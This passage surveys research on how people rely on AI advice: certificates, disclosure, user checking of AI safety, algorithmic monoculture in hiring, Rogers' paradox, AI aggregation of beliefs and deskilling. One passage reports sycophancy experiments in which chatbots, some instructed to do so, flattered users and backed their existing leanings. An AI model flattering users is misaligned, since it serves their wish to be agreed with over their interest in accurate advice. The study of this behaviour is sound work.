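The calculation assumes that a certificate can change how much weight people give to advice. Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment measured those weights but didn't test any way of raising them. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, came closer to such a test. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group had a robo-adviser, an automated system that manages investments, with no information about its quality. A second group's robo-adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a well-known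 German testing organisation, and a third group's had a mathematical proof that it took account of clients' preferences. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Average amount invested | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | €51,673 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | 3.06 |
| AI, mathematically verified | €56,020 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | 3.27 |

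The differences in money and trust between the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance. The one clear effect was that people with the verified adviser felt they better understood how it worked. On average, people entrusted more money to the human than to the AI advisers.

The result doesn't rule out an effect of certification. Given the spread of the answers, the certificate could plausibly have changed the amount invested by anything from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000. The money was also imaginary, and the description of the certified system warned that certification didn't guarantee correct functioning. Still, the coat example requires a certificate that raises the weight on the adviser from one-half to three-quarters when the manager doesn't ask an AI, and the certificate here had no effect close to that size. The amount invested isn't the same as a weight on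 advice, but it is a reasonable measure of people's willingness to rely on the adviser. Learning how the investment had turned out changed trust much more than the certificate did.

Earlier findings are mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite research in which seals on shopping websites increased trust and a 2024 experiment in which labels certifying AI did not.

Liu and Sinchaisri also list explanations as an example of a credibility investment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none. People's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 with one kind, 5.70 with the other, and 5.78 with no explanation. Their own ratings of how much they relied on the AI didn't differ clearly either. Self-ratings can miss changes in behavior, so they are weaker evidence than a measured weight of advice.

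An adviser could also try to lower people's relative trust in the AI by making them more wary of it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to flatter users and agree with them. A label disclosing that the adviser was an AI changed neither people's view of it nor their susceptibility to its advice. More detailed warnings changed their view of the AI but didn't reliably reduce its influence. If credibility works the same way, a human adviser who works to build a better reputation might succeed without gaining much influence over clients' decisions.

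### Admitting the use of AI

Being open about using AI can reduce trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, in which more than 5,000 participants trusted people less if those people admitted using AI. According to *The transparency dilemma*, the tasks ranged from communication and analytics to art.

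The University of Arizona reports in a separate article that hiding AI use is also risky, because being exposed later reduces trust even more than admitting it. A professional who uses AI may therefore be choosing between a small but certain loss of trust and the risk of a larger one.

Investors react similarly. Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans and found that participants adjusted their expectations less in response to a forecast when the analysts had used AI. They also considered AI-generated forecasts less credible. But the German savings bank experiment described earlier found no such reaction, perhaps because customers already trusted their bank.

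Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the penalty for openly using AI will fade as AI becomes more common. If it does, perceived precision depends on adoption, and the threshold for investing in credibility is no longer linear. An adviser who openly uses AI might gain credibility just because everyone else has started using it.

Liu and Sinchaisri's threshold depends on two other assumptions that lack evidence: that a certificate changes neither how often people consult the AI nor how precise they think it is. But a client who trusts a certified adviser may well stop consulting the AI. If the AI would have misled that client, the certificate is worth more to the adviser than the threshold implies.

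An experiment could test these assumptions by randomly assigning both the adviser's certificate and access to an AI. Comparing the certificate's benefit with and without AI access would show whether access raises or lowers that benefit. Letting some participants choose whether to open the AI's advice would also show whether the certificate affects that choice.

### When users stop checking the AI

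An AI developer can earn trust by making a safe product, but this costs money. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models whether it pays. The paper defines trust as checking less often, so a user who trusts an AI completely uses it without ever checking what it does. In the model, users and developers meet repeatedly, and each group tends to copy the strategies that have worked best for its members.

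In the paper's main example, a developer earns 4 per round when someone uses its system. Making the system safe costs 0.5, and an unsafe one incurs a penalty of 0.1. If the system is unsafe, users who check it leave after the first of ten rounds. The developer's average earnings per round are as follows.

| User | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the AI and never checks | 3.5 | 3.9 |
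| Uses the AI and checks | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Never uses the AI | −0.5 | 0 |

Let n be the share of people who use the AI and u the share of those users who never check. From these payoffs, the developer's return to making a safe product instead of an unsafe one is

n(3.61 − 3.51u) − 0.5

With u held constant, wider use raises this return, because the cost of safety is the same however many people use the system. If half of the users check, the return rises from −0.5 with no users to about 1.4 when everyone uses the AI. Less checking lowers the return, and when everyone uses the AI and more than about 89% never check, the unsafe product is more profitable. If new users are less careful than the early ones, checking falls as use widens, and someone who counts only users could conclude that developers have a growing reason to be safe when that reason is weakening.

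Users who keep checking an AI system protect everyone else, but only they do the work, so each user has a reason to leave the checking to others. One strategy in the model is to check every time until the system has been safe for three rounds in a row, and then a quarter of the time. If each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.1, never checking gives a higher payoff than this strategy once about 93% of developers are safe. If each check lowers it by 0.5, the threshold falls to about 48%.

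In Bashir and colleagues' simulations with low penalties, developers came to offer safe systems when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the market cycled as users relaxed, developers cut corners and users became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, people eventually stopped using the AI and developers stopped making it safe. In another set of simulations, where users and developers learned by trial and error, some developers continued to offer safe systems at higher checking costs. Random experimentation kept some cautious users in the population, and in the version with the most experimentation, 56% of developers still offered safe systems at a cost of 2.

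If the penalty is larger than the 0.5 cost of safety, the safe product earns more even when nobody checks, and it becomes stable for developers to make safe AI and everyone to use it. In this example, it is also stable for developers to leave the AI unsafe and people to refuse to use it, however large the penalty, so checking can still affect which of the two outcomes the market reaches. Bashir and colleagues conclude that good outcomes require both affordable checking and meaningful penalties.

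The model generously assumes that regulators penalize an unsafe developer whenever someone uses its system, even if that user never checks. If regulators learn about unsafe systems mainly from users' complaints, less checking would also weaken the penalty. The model also treats all users as equally able to check, and its results come from assumed payoffs and simulations, not from observations of real users.

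### Choosing between good and bad AI systems

In that model, checking a system always reveals whether it is safe, but real users may be unable to tell even after checking. If buyers can't recognise quality, they will pay only what an average product is worth. Sellers of good products with higher costs then leave the market, which lowers the average quality further. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for bad used cars.

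*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the buyers' side of this problem with 330 participants. Each made 30 decisions about skin-cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. The chosen AI's answer became the decision, so participants were delegating rather than taking advice.

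Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The label was imperfect because a third of the lemons, or low-quality systems, also had high accuracy scores. The designers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so whether it made sense to hand over a decision depended on how many systems were lemons.

| Lemons among ten systems | Expected accuracy, random choice | Expected accuracy, choosing a high label |
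|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

With six lemons, the label makes delegation worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Participants delegated no more often, but they chose better systems when they did. The label gave them about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten decisions with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine lemons, there was no clear gain.

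Participants adjusted how often they delegated far too little to the quality of the market. Across the groups with and without labels, they delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons and about a third when there were nine. Those without labels learned little about how common lemons were, despite getting feedback after every decision. They overestimated the number when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. Because the list of systems changed after each decision, participants could not learn which particular systems to trust, as people can with an assistant they use every day.

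Another group faced nine lemons but could see each system's data quality as well as its accuracy, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. Yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system would almost certainly have done better. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

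These results mean that a visible sign of quality can help a provider win customers from rivals without persuading more people to use AI. The experiment could not test whether providers would respond by building better systems, because it had no real sellers and its prices were fixed. Providers might instead focus on whatever the label measures. In the market with nine lemons, three of the four systems with a high accuracy label were lemons.

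## Do decisions get worse overall when everyone consults the same AI?

Decisions can get worse overall when everyone consults the same AI, even if it is more accurate than any one person, because a second decision-maker who uses it is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. In the main model of this problem, which concerns hiring, the known examples show small losses, and there is no loss if the shared system is accurate enough. A different kind of loss can build up over time if people stop finding things out for themselves, or if an AI learns from beliefs it has already influenced. Almost all of this is theory. In the largest relevant experiment, AI advice made people's choices more alike and also made their answers more accurate on questions with right answers.

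### Two firms and one list of candidates

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy everyone's harvest if they all plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual goes wrong.

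In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but the two firms' staff make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

In an invented example with three candidates, one is worth 100 to whichever firm hires them, and the other two are worth nothing.

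| Star's place on the list | Staff ranking | Algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 55% |
| Second | 30% | 26% |
| Third | 20% | 19% |

Suppose both firms use their staff. The firm that chooses first hires the star half the time. If it hires a weak candidate instead, the second firm hires the star if its own list puts the star above the remaining weak candidate. The chance of that is 65%, which is the 50% of lists with the star first plus half of the 30% with the star second. The chance that one of the firms hires the star is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%.

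If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so they miss the star only when the star is last. One of them hires the star 81% of the time. When the first firm misses, the second has only a 58% chance (26/45) of hiring the star, because it is relying on a list that has just been wrong. If the second firm had used the less accurate staff instead, it would have had a 65% chance.

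Both firms will still choose the algorithm. The next table shows the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over the cases where it chooses first and where it chooses second.

| | Rival uses staff | Rival uses algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses staff | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Firm uses algorithm | 44.5 | 40.5 |

For example, if both firms use the algorithm, each gets the star 55% of the time when it chooses first and 26% when it chooses second, an average of 40.5%. If neither uses it, each gets the star 41.3% of the time. Both are therefore slightly worse off when they both use the algorithm, even though each firm gains by using it whatever its rival does. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

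The best outcome in this example is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its staff, which gives an 84.1% chance of hiring the star. If each firm independently uses the algorithm with probability p, the chance in per cent is

82.5 + 3.25p − 4.75p²

This curve peaks at about 83.1% when adoption is around a third, and falls below its starting level once adoption passes about 68%. Partial adoption is best here because two different lists catch more mistakes than one. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, by contrast, partial adoption was worst when the focal adviser's target was right, because the adviser had to guess who had consulted the AI.

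Improving the algorithm can also make hiring worse over part of the range. Suppose the algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the staff and improves in the proportions shown in the first table. At first only one firm gains from using it, and the chance of hiring the star rises from 82.5% to 83.5%. Once the algorithm puts the star first about 53% of the time, both firms use it and the chance drops to 80.6%. The chance doesn't return to 82.5% until the algorithm puts the star first 62.5% of the time.

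### When the errors produce this result

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result under two conditions. For the first, let π and σ be two independent lists of equal accuracy. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the first and second candidates on π, and σ₁ the value of the first candidate on σ. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

The first condition is that a list's first choice is better on average than its second, even when another equally accurate list has someone else at the top. A firm choosing second therefore does better with its own list than with an equally accurate list that its rival has already used. The second condition is that a firm choosing second does better if the first firm used a less accurate list, since that firm is more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

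The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own staff. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, that firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, that firm earns the same with either. By the second condition, this is less than it would earn if both firms used their staff. Making the algorithm very slightly better gives both firms a clear reason to use it, but doesn't make up the loss.

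Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors. In it, the probability of a list with d pairs in the wrong order is proportional to φ^(−d), where φ is greater than 1 and a higher φ means greater accuracy. The conditions also hold for three candidates whose scores have bell-shaped errors. But they can fail with 15 candidates and errors from the Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme errors. A firm can then do better by sharing its rival's list. In the Plackett–Luce model, each place on the list is filled by a weighted lottery among the remaining candidates. Sharing a list makes no difference there, because the next name on it is just as good as the result of a new lottery.

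The losses in the paper's numerical examples are modest. In one case with three candidates and bell-shaped errors, total value is about 4% lower than if both firms had used their staff. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger losses are possible, particularly if some candidates cost a firm more than they produce.

### How much can firms lose?

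*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings, the total value of the people hired in the worst equilibrium is at least half the total in the best arrangement. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the original model.) In an equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its own choice of ranking. The ratio of the best total to the worst equilibrium total, called the price of anarchy, is therefore never above 2.

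To see why, consider the people firms hire in the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, an earlier firm may already have hired some of them before the firm that would have chosen them gets its turn. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium has at least half of that value too, because it also employs them. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when the firms' turns come, and firms could expect to get at least that much by switching to the rankings they use in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be earning at least as much.

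This argument assumes that no candidate has a negative value, although Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed negative values. It also assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to order any two candidates correctly as incorrectly, wherever it places the others. If rankings are biased, the limit rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², where δ measures the size of the bias. At δ = 0.2, the limit is about 2.6. With unlimited bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

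A limit of 2 isn't very reassuring by itself, because it still allows firms to lose half of the possible value. In the star example the ratio is only 1.04 (84.1/81). In the case that Kleinberg and colleagues use to show that the ratio can approach 2, all firms use a ranking that identifies the best candidate but gives no information about the rest. They would do better if they all switched to another shared ranking that puts the best two candidates near the top, so the loss has little to do with a lack of diversity.

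### Pooling many judgments in one system

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, change two other assumptions of the original model, which Raghavan helped develop. They doubt that firms' own judgments are independent. Hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. A second firm catches fewer of the first firm's mistakes when both make the same ones, just as a person adds less to an AI when their errors are correlated.

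Their other change is to give the shared system more information than any single firm has. A vendor could build an ensemble, which combines the estimates separate firms would have made. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan gave each firm an estimate of every candidate's value, with a typical error of 0.5. They compared firms using separate estimates, firms sharing one such estimate, and firms sharing the average of all the estimates. Firms sharing the average made the best hires, firms using separate estimates came close behind, and firms sharing a single estimate did worst.

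Averaging the judgments of 25 firms cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.36 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both pooling and diversity therefore offer much less when errors are correlated. Pooling may also be impractical, because a vendor would have to collect judgments from every firm's hiring managers, and avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to buy an algorithm.

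Critics also worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Their point about the total is fair, but the algorithm still affects who goes without one.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared source of information can stop people from trying things. Suppose a good restaurant has a few bad nights when it opens. If everyone reads the same reviews and goes wherever looks best, nobody returns to find out that the restaurant is good. If diners belong to separate groups that don't share reviews, one group may have better luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people choosing between two options in this way are more likely to misidentify the better one when they share all their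 information. Platforms can reduce the problem by sometimes showing less-proven options, as Google and Netflix do.

### Why cheap copying may not help a population

People who copy an answer from others, or from an AI, add nothing to what the population knows. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that a population may therefore be no better off on average when its members can copy each other with little effort, a result now known as Rogers' paradox.

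Suppose the right choice is worth 1. People can always find it for themselves, at a cost of 0.4, or they can copy a random person's choice from the previous period for free. In each period there is a 10% chance that the world changes and old answers become useless. If a share q of people learn for themselves, the share of copiers who are right, C, satisfies

C = 0.9 × [q + (1 − q)C]

When nearly everyone learns for themselves, copiers are right about 90% of the time. They earn 0.9, while learners earn 0.6, so copying spreads. As it does, more copiers copy other copiers, whose answers may be out of date. Copiers and learners earn the same when only one person in six still learns for themselves, because copiers are then right 60% of the time (C = 0.6). Everyone then earns 0.6, as they would if copying were impossible. Decisions have become worse, because only two-thirds of people choose correctly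 instead of all of them, but the effort saved makes up for it.

In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI to simulations of this kind. After each period, the simulation reset the AI's chance of being right to the population's average success. People could consult the AI without penalty, but learning for themselves carried a penalty that directly reduced their chance of success. Average success settled at about 0.58, the same as when everyone had to learn alone. Lowering the AI's penalty or raising its reliability, relative to copying another person, didn't change this average.

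Switching off the AI whenever people would do better by themselves reduced their reliance on it but did not raise average success either. Average success did rise when people checked the AI's answer and learned for themselves if it was wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time and a person's own learning succeeds 63% of the time, at least one succeeds 85% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.37). But this assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer, and participants in many of the experiments described earlier were not good at that.

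The paradox also depends on the AI having only information that people have discovered. Collins and colleagues found that average success could rise substantially if the AI learned on its own, for example by running code or testing ideas, and did so reliably and with few resources. Average success fell if the AI's conclusions were often wrong and people didn't check them.

### An AI that learns from beliefs it has influenced

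An AI can distort how people combine what they already know, even if nobody needs to discover anything new. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person receives one piece of evidence about an unknown number. The best estimate is the simple average of all the evidence. Each person then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to.

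The AI's output at time t is a(t), and m(t) is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, with weights that reflect how much each person contributes to the training data. The AI updates by the rule

a(t + 1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × m(t)

A low ρ means fast updating. Each person then puts a weight β on the AI's output and 1 − β on the people they listen to. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the learning gap is the distance between that belief and the best estimate.

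Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups. The majority has two-thirds of the evidence, so it should have 67% of the influence on the final belief. Without AI it gets 78%, because its members hear mostly from each other and the minority hears from them too. Now add an AI whose training data represent the groups in proportion to their size. One group puts a weight of 0.9 on the AI and the other 0.1. By the paper's formulas, the majority's share of the influence becomes:

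| Group that relies heavily on the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 83% | 74% |
| Majority | 55% | 63% |

With the same training data, fast updating leaves the final belief further from the best estimate than it would be without AI, and slow updating leaves it closer, whichever of the two groups relies on the AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights improve on having no AI across a whole range of segregation levels and for every pattern of reliance. If it updates faster than some threshold, essentially no choice does. The AI's first output summarises people's original evidence, and a slow AI stays close to that summary. A fast one keeps retraining on beliefs that social contact and its own answers have already shaped. Shared use of an AI could also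 undermine the ensembles that Hedden and Raghavan favour, because the judgments being pooled would no longer be independent.

The case for slow updating depends on the truth staying fixed and all the evidence arriving at the start. In the simulations by Collins and colleagues, where the world keeps changing, an AI that updated too rarely lowered average success. The two models together suggest that an AI should update quickly on new evidence but not treat repetitions of its own answers as evidence. Neither model shows how a developer could distinguish new evidence from those repetitions.

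Changing the training weights can help or hurt. If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes the final belief worse, and more segregation increases the damage. Giving the minority more than half of the weight can help, but if people rely on the AI only a little, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. With little segregation, the added weight overcorrects, and with a lot of segregation, the groups have too little contact to correct the AI's bias.

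Acemoglu and colleagues find that local AI systems work better than a single global one. They imagine two topics, with each group having first-hand evidence about only one of them. If each topic has its own AI, trained only on the group with evidence about that topic, beliefs about both topics improve, however fast the systems update. Replacing these systems with a single global one makes beliefs about at least one topic worse. However, much of this advantage comes from assuming that each local AI learns from the right people from the start, and that those people rely on it more than others do. In practice, developers may not know who is well informed about each topic.

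### Choices can become more alike and more accurate

A shared AI could also make people's decisions differ more. Chatbots tend to flatter users and favour their existing views (sycophancy), so two people who lean in opposite directions may get different advice from the same system. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, conducted in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults and 30 tasks, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger.

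Each participant did ten tasks. In each task, they read about a decision, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The researchers randomly assigned one of these conditions for each task. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and in some conversations it had instructions to make participants feel confident in their initial leaning.

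| Condition | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | Change in gap between opposite-leaning groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.03 standard deviations |

Without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by about a fifth, although most of its arguments supported what the user already thought. The more sycophantic version had no clear effect on the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

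The researchers think that participants learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its tendency to agree with them. This is supported by the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more in their answers than those who used it less. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the convergence was towards the truth. On tasks that depend on personal values, such as how much to give a stranger, similar choices are neither better nor worse in themselves. The results may not carry over to political or personal conflicts, where people have more reason to want to be agreed with.

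The experiment measured the distance between two groups' average choices, so we can't tell from it whether participants started making the same mistakes. Shared mistakes may not matter much for people who act separately, but they do matter when a group combines its members' judgments. Suppose the right answer to a question is 200. Half of a committee would guess 150 and the other half 250, but after consulting the same AI they all guess 210. Each member's error has fallen from 50 to 10, but if the committee acts on its average guess, its error has risen from 0 to 10.

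## Can good advice erode the skill and knowledge behind good decisions?

Good advice can erode skill and knowledge if people learn mainly by working through decisions themselves and the advice gives them less reason to do so. In several short experiments, people who had used AI did worse once researchers took it away. There is much less evidence from working professionals. Theorists have also shown that very accurate advice could improve decisions at first but eventually leave people deciding worse than they would without AI. That result depends on how much new knowledge still comes from other sources, including AI itself.

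The earlier models of reduced checking covered a single decision. The losses described here build up over many decisions, so a trial that lasts an hour or a month could easily miss them.

### Performance after the AI is taken away

The most discussed field evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies performed without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found them in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

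Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists weaknesses that other researchers have raised. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, though a loss of skill should have reduced both.

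In contrast, a smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so the result could reflect differences between individuals. It is also possible that AI helps beginners learn what to look for but makes experienced doctors less attentive.

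Experiments with random assignment avoid some of these problems. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new Python library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, code reading and debugging, and they were not significantly more productive during the task. Developers who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's code by hand learned more than those who delegated the work. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have chosen the more demanding approach. The trial had 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling.

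*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar effect in reading comprehension. The final sample had 168 people, about half of whom had AI help at first. Everyone did the last three problems without AI. Those who had used it earlier solved 76% of them, and the control group solved 89%. People in the AI group skipped 8% of these problems, so at least 5 points of the 13-point gap came from wrong answers rather than giving up.

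*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it cost less. After the help ended, those who had asked for it did worse than those who hadn't. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, because people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask.

How people use AI seems to matter at least as much as whether they have it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to think about what they were handing over to an AI assistant. When they later worked without AI, people who had received the feedback performed about as well as a control group that had never had the assistant. The feedback seems to have prevented a loss of skill, but it didn't make people better than they would have been without AI.

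All of these experiments were short, and none shows that people permanently lose skills they already had. Such losses would matter even where the AI is always available. A doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided is less likely to notice when the AI has misread it.

### When more help lowers long-run output

Aouad and colleagues model how skill loss could outweigh the benefit of AI. In their model, output depends on the sum of a worker's effort, the worker's skill and the AI's help (a more general version also lets skill and help interact). People work only until more effort is no longer worthwhile. The more they work, the faster their skill grows, but skill also fades over time.

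In an invented example, output rises by 1 for each unit of this sum up to 10, and by 0.5 for each unit beyond that. People count each unit of effort as a loss of 0.8 units of output, so they work until the sum reaches 10. Novices have a skill of 0 and experts a skill of 10. Each month, a novice's chance of becoming an expert is 1% plus one percentage point for each unit of effort, and 5% of experts become novices again.

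| AI's help | Novice's effort | Long-run share of experts | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 69% | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 58% | 11.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 44% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 17% | 10.8 |
| 12 | 0 | 17% | 11.8 |

Average output rises with AI help up to about 7 units, then falls. At 10 units, novices can reach the same output as before without working, so few of them become experts. Beyond that, more help raises output again because novices are already making no effort.

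More help never lowers the output of someone whose skill stays the same. Average output falls only because more people are novices. Aouad and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

Output dips only if, at the point where novices are about to stop working, extra help reduces a novice's chance of becoming an expert by a larger percentage than it increases an expert's output advantage over a novice. In the example, these rates are 100% and 10% per unit of help. Skill must also fade fast enough, since people who never forget will all become experts eventually. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem to arise more with advanced or newly learned skills, such as using a new programming library, than with basic ones.

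This model assumes that workers ignore how today's effort affects their future skill. Workers who planned ahead would work harder, but Aouad and colleagues report that output can still fall in a version of the model with such workers.

Unreliable AI can also lower the quality of work, even if nobody's skill changes. Suppose a report's quality equals the share of the necessary work that gets done, and doing all of it takes effort equivalent to 0.2 units of quality. An AI can do part of the work but fails 10% of the time, and the writer must decide how much to do before knowing whether it has failed. A rational writer leaves the AI's part to the AI. As that part grows from nothing to the whole report, average quality falls from 1 to 0.9. The writer still gains, because quality minus effort rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

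In this example, a more reliable AI can also lower quality. If the AI offers to write the whole report but works only 79% of the time, the writer does everything and quality is 1. If it works 81% of the time, the writer does nothing and average quality drops to 0.81.

Aouad and colleagues show that the effect of a more capable but unreliable AI depends on how the returns to extra work diminish. If p(x) is output from a total input of x, they measure this by

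A(x) = −p″(x) / p′(x)

If A rises with x, more capable AI at first lowers average output. If A falls with x, as it does when output is logarithmic, more capable AI always raises average output. Output can fall because people choose their effort before they see what the AI has produced, so letting them check its work first would help.

### Knowledge that nobody is paid to produce

People who stop learning for themselves may also stop adding to what everyone else knows, like the copiers in Rogers' paradox. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, might explain the solution on a public forum. The engineer benefits mainly from the working program, while the explanation helps strangers. If an AI fixes the bug, the engineer has no explanation to post.

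*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a model around this side effect of learning. In the model, a decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. Each is represented by an unknown number that people have to estimate. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are within 1 of the true values.

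A person's estimate for their own case has a precision of

Y = 1/σ² + λe + τ

Here σ² is the uncertainty before any learning, e is the person's effort, λ is how much each unit of effort reveals and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. The precision of general knowledge, X, changes from one generation of decision-makers to the next:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + ke) + Σ²

The term ke is what the whole community's effort adds to general knowledge, and k is larger when more people pool what they learn. Knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and Σ² measures how fast.

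Let G(X) be the probability that a bell-shaped error with precision X is smaller than 1. A person's expected payoff is then

G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

The last term is the cost of effort, and α is greater than 1. The person works until the benefit of a little more effort equals its cost:

λ × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α − 1)

where g is the slope of G. More general knowledge makes effort more rewarding, because knowing your own case is useful only if you also understand the general problem. More accurate AI advice makes effort less rewarding, because the person already knows most of what matters about the case. The person's own contribution to general knowledge doesn't appear in this equation at all. It is too small to affect that person's own decision, and nobody pays for it.

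### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best

The next table shows where the model settles in the long run if σ² = 1, λ = 1, k = 10, Σ² = 0.25 and α = 2. These values are only for illustration.

| AI's precision | Effort | General estimate right | Own-case estimate right | Decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.075 | 76% | 85% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.035 | 69% | 92% | 63% |
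| 4 | 0.008 | 53% | 97% | 51% |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 28% | 99.7% | 28% |

A moderately accurate AI improves decisions, but a very accurate one makes them much worse. Welfare (the success rate minus the cost of effort) peaks at a precision of about 1.2. Beyond that, better advice adds little because people already estimate their own cases well, while each loss of general knowledge does more damage as that knowledge becomes scarcer.

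The damage takes time to appear. If a community that has never used AI starts using an AI with a precision of 8, the share of correct decisions rises from 60% to 83%, because people still have the general knowledge that earlier generations built up. The next two generations get 74% and 68% right, and the figure eventually falls to 28%, so a trial limited to the first generation would show a large improvement and miss the decline.

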